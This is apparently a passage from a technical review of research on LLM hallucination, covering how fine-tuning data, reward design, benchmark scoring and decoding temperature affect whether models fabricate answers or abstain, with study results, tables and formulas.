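A model can try many arguments that don't work, and Lean will reject them before anyone presents them as proofs. People still have to judge whether the theorem is interesting and confirm that its formal statement means what they intended. The lighthouse keeper's birthplace doesn't follow from anything else the model has learned, so no program like Lean can check it, and someone would have to find a record of it.

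## Experiments that change what models learn in fine-tuning

A model asked for a lighthouse keeper's birthplace should abstain if nobody can find a record of it. Whether the model abstains depends heavily on how fine-tuning handled questions it could not answer.

### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the way its fine-tuning data answered unfamiliar questions. When a fine-tuning example is familiar, the base model already associates the question with its answer, and training can build on that. When the example is unfamiliar, there is little to build on. Training can still reduce the loss by teaching the model what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

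$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal L(P,s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $x_i$ is a prompt, $s_i$ is its target answer or reward function, and $\mathcal L$ is the loss. $P$ is a probability distribution over responses that does not depend on $x_i$, so $P_{\text{unf}}$ is the single distribution with the lowest loss across all the unfamiliar examples.

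In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce target answers. When it can't predict which answer goes with which unfamiliar example, it minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to that answer's frequency among those examples. Suppose half of them have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives 25% to each of A, B, C and D has an average loss of $\ln 4\approx1.39$. Giving 50% each to B and C lowers the loss to $\ln 2\approx0.69$, although the model still can't predict which of the two is the answer to any particular question.

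Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B twice on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In both runs, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in one run, but in the other, half were B and half were C.

On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the right answer was A or D. The two fine-tuning runs differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference in predictions.

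A preference for two letters is an artificial error, so the researchers also used TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. They compared three ways of labelling the training questions.

| Labels in fine-tuning | Response as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
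| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | "I don't know" about equally often, however familiar the question |

In the control with random labels, the model saw just as many examples of abstaining but didn't learn when to abstain. To be useful, the "I don't know" labels have to be on the questions that this particular model can't answer.

For that to work, the model must also have an internal signal of what is unfamiliar, and Ferrando and colleagues found such a signal in base models. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. It doesn't predict what a model will do when asked about a half-familiar name like Andrej Karpathy's.

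### When a guess pays

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from target answers. A reward function scores each response, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The blind guess is therefore the response that earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues compared two reward functions. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

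$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$$

The expected reward for answering, $5p-3$, is above zero only if $p$, the chance of being right, is above 60%. If the reward for abstaining is 0, the model should answer when it is more than 60% sure and abstain otherwise. If the reward for abstaining is −3, answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A random guess on a four-option question gets −1.75 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining in the second case but worse in the first.

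On unfamiliar questions, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed, while the model that lost nothing for abstaining increasingly abstained.

More generally, let a correct answer earn $a$, a wrong one cost $b$, and an abstention earn $c$. Answering pays if

$$p>\frac{b+c}{a+b}$$

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so $a=1$ and $b=c=0$. The threshold is then zero, and a model scores best by always guessing. A model that abstains when unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why fabrication survives fine-tuning, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores.

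In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's scoring guide, "I don't know" might score lower (3 or 4 points out of 10) than a fair answer with some made-up content (5 or 6).

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty $L$ for each wrong answer. The threshold formula gives $L/(1+L)$, so a benchmark that wants answers only above a confidence of $t$ should set

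$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kang and colleagues' scores of +2 and −3 are equivalent to a penalty of 1.5.) No single penalty suits every use, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in each question.

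They tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with two small OpenAI models. For the second and fourth rows of the table, they used an open rubric with no penalty and told the model to make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
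| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the rubric, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. With the rubric, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher. GPT-5-mini's abstentions also seem to have been sensible. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was correct.

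A second experiment tested whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With this safeguard, the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows mean scores before and after adding the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
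|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowers every model's score, so developers who care about accuracy have a reason to leave it out. When errors carry a penalty of 1, it raises every score, whether or not the question states the penalty. Stating the scoring rule matters mainly under accuracy scoring, where it turns the loss into a small gain. But that gain comes from a prompt that picks the better of the two answers, which the researchers used in place of the consistency check because abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty.

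With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling the models the penalty made them abstain more often, but still far too rarely.

The argument about incentives is therefore well supported in its claims that standard benchmarks reward guessing and that models trained on such rewards learn to guess. There is less evidence that benchmark scores influence developers' decisions strongly enough to explain why current models fabricate. Some developers have clearly resisted the incentive, since Google's most cautious Gemini 4 models rarely guess on AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues also note that real users seldom say how confident they want a model to be, so a model that does well with open rubrics still needs a sensible default.

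### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Supervised fine-tuning can also do harm by teaching a model true facts that are new to it. People or other models often write the training examples, which can include facts the base model hasn't learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model.

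"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" first tested which facts the base model already knew by asking it each question 170 times, using ten different few-shot prompts. The paper classified a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. It then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

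The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and was noticeably worse at answering other questions. A linear formula fitted the results well ($R^2=0.86$):

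$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. For a training set that is half known and half unknown examples, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

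The most extreme case was a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts. Between the early stopping point and the end of training, its accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Learning new answers to one kind of question, such as where a place is, could also lower accuracy on other kinds, such as who founded a company.

The best results came from training on facts that the base model got right with some prompts and wrong with others, rather than on the facts it answered most reliably alone. This training also improved its answers to similar questions that it had answered inconsistently. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took these findings into account by aligning their fine-tuning examples with knowledge already in the model.

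Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. This fits the blind guess, but unlike Kang and colleagues' experiments, their experiment counts errors on facts the model used to know. The blind guess concerns facts the model never knew, and a model could lose old facts without becoming more willing to guess.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that fine-tuning causes hallucinations mainly because models lose old facts. They first replicated the harm in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they left the new facts out.

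They then taught the smallest model invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from a habit of giving baseless answers, both kinds of name should cause it, because the model had no prior basis for linking either to a country.

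| Invented places | Fall in accuracy on real places, 10,000 new facts | Fall with a million new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 2.1 points | 0 to 4 points |
| Realistic names | 10.3 points | 39 points |

Names that mixed realistic pieces with random ones fell in between, at 3.8 and 7.2 points for 10,000 facts. The model represents "Bergadena" much as it represents real cities, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. An identifier has a more distinct representation, and learning about it barely changes the answer for Milan.

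This is fairly strong evidence that the lost accuracy comes from interference between similar names. It isn't evidence against the blind guess, because every test question was about a fact the model could previously recall. The experiment doesn't measure whether training a model on a million invented places would make it more likely to name a country for a place that wasn't in its training data.

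In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that the composition of the new facts matters more than their number. They used synthetic biographies with four facts per person, such as university and degree subject. When all the training examples of one kind of fact were new to the model, its accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about. Keeping some known examples of the same kind made the drop much smaller.

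Models trained on new facts also paid less attention to the person's name when answering. A small amount of training on known facts near the end restored this attention and reduced the errors. A model that attends less to the name has to rely more on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone. Its answers would then resemble guesses made without knowing the name, although the evidence linking attention to errors is mostly correlational.

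Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to avoid the harm. In *self-distillation*, they saved a copy of the model after brief training on known facts, then trained the model further with a penalty for moving its next-token probabilities away from the copy's. This reduced the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The second method updated only the attention layers. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

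### Teaching models to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) taught models to abstain when they lack a fact, which methods that protect old facts don't do. It used a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold formula, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%.

The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If both score −1, neither is above average, so the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer still scores −1, the abstention is above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. But when the group also contains a correct answer, the abstention can fall below average, which discourages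 the model from abstaining on questions it can sometimes answer.

The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, answering without access to documents. The abstention column is the share of answers that were neither correct nor wrong.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised, true answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
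| Supervised, "I don't know" for questions the model never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement, −1 for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement, 0 for abstaining (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Changing the reward for abstention from −1 to 0 cut wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5% of all questions and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. This supports the reward arithmetic at a larger scale than Kang and colleagues' experiments.

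In this experiment, supervised training on "I don't know" made the model abstain almost as often as TruthRL did, but it didn't make the model's answers more reliable. Of the questions it attempted, the model got 37% right, compared with 38% for the released model and 60% for TruthRL. Gekhman and colleagues had better results when they relabelled unknown facts with "I don't know".

The drop in correct answers also varies between models. After TruthRL, Qwen2.5 7B answered 12.9% of questions incorrectly, down from 61.4%, but its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, and it abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions.

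### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, nearly all of which have answers. A model that abstains on such a problem receives no reward, so we expect this training to discourage abstention.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement finetuning to train four small models on competition mathematics. They then tested the models on problems that lacked necessary information and on factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. Although each prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know", three of the models refused at most 9% of these questions. One model was asked to find a number erased from a list of consecutive integers, but wasn't told where the list began. It assumed that the list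 had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Next, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for refusing those. Three of the four models now refused 70% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions, including the factual ones. The fourth, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused almost none of the mathematical ones. Accuracy usually fell by a few percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, it fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems.

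This reward still gave nothing for abstaining on a solvable problem that was too hard for the model. It therefore trained models to detect missing information in a question, but didn't directly train them to detect gaps in their own knowledge. All five tests of answerable questions were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered.

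Larger models show a similar effect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should abstain from answering, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. Two reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary versions they were built from. In another model family, Tülu 3, the training stage that reduced abstention was reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

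Longer reasoning generally made the problem worse. Some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, which is good evidence of a control failure. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with their ordinary fine-tuned versions and likewise traces the weakness to reasoning training. It reports that rewarding more economical reasoning improves abstention.

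These models are small or date from 2025 or earlier. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, including newer ones, on features added to the video game Minecraft after the models' training data ended, so the questions were unfamiliar but had real answers. Of 13 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, eight abstained significantly less with it on, by 14 percentage points on average, and none abstained significantly more.

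Most of the lost abstentions became claims that the thing in the question didn't exist. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B answered that the game had no such item, so it would give 0 points. The game had added it, and the correct answer was 4. Questioning the premise is the right response to an invented bookshop, but absence from the training data doesn't distinguish an invented item from a recent one. The answer "I don't recognise this item" would have been supported in both cases, while flatly denying that the item exists is itself a fabrication.

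Very little training may reverse the damage, at least for questions with missing information. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained on one unanswerable arithmetic problem, with ten small updates to the weights. They prompted a frozen copy of the model to abstain when appropriate, and trained the original, without that prompt, to match the copy's probabilities. This improved abstention on seven benchmarks in mathematics, history and science. For two of the Qwen3 models they tested, it worked better than training on more than a thousand examples.

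One arithmetic problem can't have taught the models which historical questions are unanswerable, so they must already have been able to detect many of them. The training changed how they responded. This doesn't mean that a single example could fix fabrication about obscure people, because a reader can find a missing premise by checking the question but can't tell from a question about the lighthouse keeper whether a model has learned her birthplace.

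### Lost answers

A model that abstains more will also decline some questions it would have answered correctly. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of all questions. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. This is a large improvement if each error is penalized 1 point, but a loss under ordinary accuracy scoring, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies.

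The loss of correct answers can be much larger. Wei and colleagues used supervised training to teach Qwen2.5 7B to say "I don't know" to questions it never got right. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 22.7% to 9.8%, and it abstained on about 79%. A benchmark made up only of unanswerable questions can't measure this loss.

### Shorter and vaguer text

In longer text, a model can avoid errors by leaving out details instead of refusing, so the reward has to be chosen more carefully. If the reward is *precision*, the share of claims in a response that are true, a biography with a single certain fact scores 100%. Adding nine facts that are each 90% likely to be true lowers the expected precision to 91%, so the model earns a higher reward by stating only the certain fact. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that models learn this shortcut and write much shorter,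 less detailed responses.

Kang and colleagues' scores of +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one avoid this problem when applied to each claim separately. A claim that is 90% likely to be true earns $5\times0.9-3=1.5$ points on average, so including the nine facts adds an average of 13.5 points. The model should include every claim that is more than 60% likely to be true and leave out the rest.

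Checking every claim during training is slow and expensive, though, so developers often train a separate *reward model* to predict the score. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also guess blindly on unfamiliar answers. A reward model learns to give unfamiliar answers high scores if all those in its training data are correct, and low scores if they are all wrong. The high scores are more harmful because they reward the main model for making things up.

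One experiment compared two reward models for biographies and plot summaries. The standard one learned from GPT-3.5's texts, which contained many true details that Llama 2 7B didn't know, so it learned that unfamiliar details are often true. The "conservative" one learned from Llama 2 7B's own texts, where details about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false. The table gives the average share of true claims after training Llama 2 7B with each method.

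| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones, so shorter text alone doesn't explain the improvement. Its answers about unfamiliar subjects were vaguer, though. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy, while this one wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. The same automatic checker labelled the reward models' training data and graded the final texts, so the results may overstate the gain.

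Other researchers reward coverage directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the ideal response as one with high precision and high *recall*, the share of relevant true facts that the response includes. A one-sentence biography would score badly on recall. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a "fundamental trade-off" between detailed responses and factual accuracy. Some trade-off is unavoidable for a model with limited knowledge, since any uncertain detail might be wrong. But rewarding each true claim, unlike rewarding precision alone, trains the model to keep details it is likely to get right.

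### Effects on other kinds of writing

Some vagueness is acceptable in a biography if it reduces errors, but it makes a story worse. Tests that have one right answer per question or count true claims can't detect whether factuality training makes a model's stories duller or more alike. Plot summaries, for example, can't be used to test this, because a summary reports what happens in an existing film and any invented event in it is an error.

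Kaplan and colleagues come closer by measuring factual accuracy and general quality after the same training. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 varied instructions and had a larger model judge its responses.

| Training | Responses that the judge preferred | Accuracy on known facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
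| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation gave better factual accuracy than standard fine-tuning with no loss of general quality, while training only the attention layers lowered quality by about three points. But the quality score is an average over many kinds of request, so it could hide worse stories or research ideas. These methods protect facts the model already has but don't train it to abstain, and abstention training might affect creative writing differently.

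Kang and colleagues' control with random labels suggests how to limit such an effect. Their model learned to abstain selectively only when the training data linked "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. Similarly, fine-tuning data could include a factual question about an unfamiliar name, answered with "I don't know", and a request for a story using the same name, answered with a story. These examples might teach a model to base its response on the request as well as the name. To test this, researchers would have to score the same model on both kinds of prompt.

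## Experiments with decoding methods

Developers can change how a model turns probabilities into text without retraining it, so decoding methods are an easy way to try to reduce fabrication while preserving invention. But these methods rely on the model's existing probabilities, which may not reflect the missing fact.

### What temperature can and cannot do

Suppose a user asks who designed a famous bridge. The model gives the right engineer a probability of 0.9 and splits the other 0.1 evenly among nine wrong names. The user then asks who designed an obscure footbridge. The model never learned this, so it gives each of ten names, one of which is right, a probability of 0.1.

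Moving from temperature 1 to temperature $t$ raises each probability to the power $1/t$, then rescales the results to add up to one. At $t=2$, the right answer's probability of 0.9 for the famous engineer becomes $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$ before rescaling. The nine wrong names also total about 0.95, so the model now gives the right answer only half the time.

| Temperature | Right about the famous bridge | Right about the footbridge | Errors if half the questions are of each kind |
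|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 70% |

A low temperature nearly eliminates random errors on the fact the model has learned. It doesn't help with the footbridge, because the ten names are equally probable and remain so at every temperature. Greedy decoding doesn't help either, because it picks one of the ten names and returns it every time. A user who asks twice may take the repetition as a sign that the model has learned the name.

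Real distributions are rarely perfectly flat, which makes this worse. If one name has a probability of 0.19 and the other nine have 0.09 each, a temperature of 0.2 raises the first name's probability to 0.82 without any new evidence for it.

Now suppose the user is writing a novel and wants a name for a bridge engineer. Here the ten equally likely names are useful, because sampling will usually give each novelist who asks a different name, while greedy decoding would give them all the same one. Using a single temperature for both this request and the footbridge question can therefore make the model more reliable on facts it knows or make its stories more varied, but it can't supply a missing fact.

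Temperature can affect whether a model abstains, though. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.2 and ten names have 0.08 each. Sampling at temperature 1 produces a name 80% of the time, but greedy decoding always abstains because no single name is more probable than "I don't know". If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.05 and the names have 0.095 each, greedy decoding never abstains. In effect, whether greedy decoding abstains depends on the sign of the margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured between a model's best answering token and its best abstaining token.

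*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses of language models, notes that lowering the temperature makes outputs more repeatable but can't prevent hallucinations that come from missing or wrong associations in the model.

### Temperature and fabrication

Ivgi and colleagues found that higher temperatures increased fabrication in lists of facts. The effect of temperature is less clear when the model has documents to read. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated from a database of made-up facts. Some questions were about entities or details that the documents didn't contain, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

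Temperature 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware (47%). In the other 48, the lowest rate came at 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would give the lowest rate in about a quarter of combinations, so the result is, if anything, weak evidence in favour of temperature 0. Roig, however, concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

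The choice of model affected fabrication much more than temperature did. On the shortest documents, with the best settings for each model, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. On longer documents, models fell into endless repetition up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. These questions test whether a model detects that a document lacks something, so they are only indirect evidence about gaps in training data.

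### Temperature and creativity

Psychologists distinguish *divergent* creativity, producing many different ideas, from *convergent* creativity, finding an idea that solves the problem within its constraints. Temperature mainly affects divergent creativity. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible correlation between temperature and convergent creativity.

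Raising the temperature also does little to change how models rank in creativity. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gave models two word-association tests at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and their ranking stayed much the same.

In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), Llama 3 8B proposed molecules that had to meet a set constraint, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The proposals became steadily more diverse as the temperature rose. The share that were valid and met the constraint stayed fairly stable at moderate temperatures, then fell noticeably at 1.25 and 1.5. Raising the temperature moderately therefore added variety with little increase in failures, at least on a task where a program can check the output.

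Too high a temperature harms performance even on simple word tasks. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) reports that 12.6% of GPT-4's answers were invalid at high temperature, where the trade-off between novelty and appropriateness also looked stricter.

Mohsin and colleagues argue that raising the temperature increases creativity but reduces factual reliability. He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) give the most direct evidence for this in *Shakespearean Sparks*. They asked four Llama models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, trivia questions that had at least three accepted answers, and sampled 50 responses to each. They measured hallucination as the share of wrong responses, and creativity as the number of different correct responses, counting those with similar meanings as one.

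For Llama 3 8B, the creativity and hallucination scores both rose when the temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0. He and colleagues conclude that creativity comes with hallucination. But their creativity score measures something very different from literary creativity. A response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer, even if a made-up detail followed, and a different made-up detail could count as a new kind of creativity. Part of the link between the two scores may therefore come from how He and colleagues defined them.

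They also took answers from every layer of the models, not only the last, and combined the two scores with equal weight. Intermediate layers often scored best, such as layer 8 of Llama 2 7B and layer 4 of Llama 2 13B, though for Llama 3 8B it was layer 30. Early layers gave less confident and more varied answers. The ranking depends on the equal weighting. Someone who needed a correct birthday would give variety no weight and might choose a different layer.

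More random sampling would increase both variety and errors even if nothing else linked them. To test whether the two share a mechanism, researchers need to change a model's components while keeping the decoding method fixed, as Glazer and colleagues do.

### Changing the prompt instead

In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of temperature and prompt wording. They gave six models 100 open-ended problems in ten scientific fields and collected ten short responses to each. Other language models rated the responses, and people checked the classifications.

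A response was an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for originality and value, and at least 3 for feasibility. It was a "defective hallucination" if it contained factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles and lacked innovation or practical use. The first definition covers any highly rated idea, even one that contains nothing false or unsupported. The table lists the share of intelligent hallucinations first and the share of defective ones second. DeepSeek-R1 had no temperature setting.

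| Model | Strict prompt, temperature 1.0 | Strict prompt, temperature 0.4 | Relaxed prompt, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% / 1.2% | – | 71.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% / 3.2% | 12.4% / 1.4% | 22.2% / 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% / 1.3% | 7.1% / 0.6% | 18.6% / 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9% / 5.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 8.3% / 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.0% / 1.7% | 6.6% / 0.9% | 10.4% / 1.2% |
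| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.2% / 8.7% | 4.7% / 7.9% | 6.3% / 4.5% |

Lowering the temperature reduced the number of both good and defective ideas in every model, but the proportions varied. DeepSeek-V3 produced about 7% fewer good ideas and fewer than half as many defective ones. GPT-4o mini produced 24% fewer good ideas and only 10% fewer defective ones.

The relaxed prompt, which encouraged innovation instead of strict adherence to facts, increased good ideas and reduced defective ones in all six models. Yang and colleagues describe the relation between the two as nonlinear. Creativity also varied by field, with most models more original in biomedicine than in environmental science. These results don't fit a fixed trade-off like the one Mohsin and colleagues propose.

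Still, the relaxed prompt may not have made the responses more accurate. A response counts as defective only if it also lacks innovation or practical use, so a more original response with the same error could avoid the label. Feasibility scores fell slightly in all six models. The counts are also small, since GPT-4o's 1.3% is 13 out of 1,000 responses.

Yang and colleagues then added examples of good and bad responses to the relaxed prompt. The share of good ideas from GPT-4o rose to 21.1%, and the share of defective ones fell to 0.3%. But the procedure chose new good examples by the same score that measured success, so the model may partly have learned what the judges rated highly.

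### Different temperatures for different prompts

Mohsin and colleagues point out that a fixed temperature has to compromise between factual accuracy and variety. A decoding method can partly avoid this by choosing the temperature to suit the request. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) added a small module that learned to choose low temperatures for mathematics, higher ones for creative writing and intermediate ones for general prompts.

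*Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trained a module to choose a temperature for each token. The module worked better than greedy decoding or a fixed mixture of temperatures. A rule based only on how spread out the probabilities were did not produce the same improvement, so the module must have used other information.

Such a module could give novelists a variety of names and still answer the question about the famous bridge correctly, but no temperature would help with the question about the footbridge. For that question, a system needs a way to detect that its answer is a guess.

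### Measuring disagreement between answers

One way is to ask the model several times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled several answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group, and "Rome" goes in another. If $p(C)$ is the probability of group $C$, the semantic entropy is

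$$-\sum_C p(C)\ln p(C)$$

It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. In the bridge example at temperature 1, it is about 0.54 for the famous bridge and $\ln 10\approx2.30$ for the footbridge. A system could abstain when the value exceeds a threshold.

Semantic entropy doesn't detect a fabrication if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Sampling at a low temperature can artificially make the answers agree. If one name has a probability of 0.19 and nine others have 0.09 each, the semantic entropy is about 2.27 at temperature 1 but only 0.85 at temperature 0.2.

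Raising the sampling temperature doesn't reliably improve the detection of hallucinations. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, it was generally less common for all the sampled answers to share one meaning, but detection didn't consistently improve because some of the extra variety was unrelated to hallucination. In *Decoding Memories* (2025), two related methods that compare sampled answers had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.77 (0.5 is chance) on four datasets with two older models. Abstaining based on either method would block many correct answers and let through many wrong ones.

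The novelist's request for a name also has a semantic entropy of 2.30. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* uses semantic entropy to measure creativity. A high value is a warning sign when the user asks a factual question, but it is desirable when the user asks for ideas. A system that abstained on every high value would refuse to write stories, so it would first have to check what the user had asked for. The wording of the request usually makes this clear, so such a system could reduce fabrication without limiting invention.

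### Contrasting layers

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to make the right answer more likely instead of detecting wrong ones. Their method, Decoding by Contrasting Layers, computes next-token probabilities from an early layer of the model as well as from the last. In their example, the model has to name the capital of Washington state. Seattle is fairly likely at every layer, while Olympia, the right answer, becomes more likely in the later ones.

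For each token, the method picks the early layer $M$ whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer $N$. It then scores each candidate $x$ by

$$\log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

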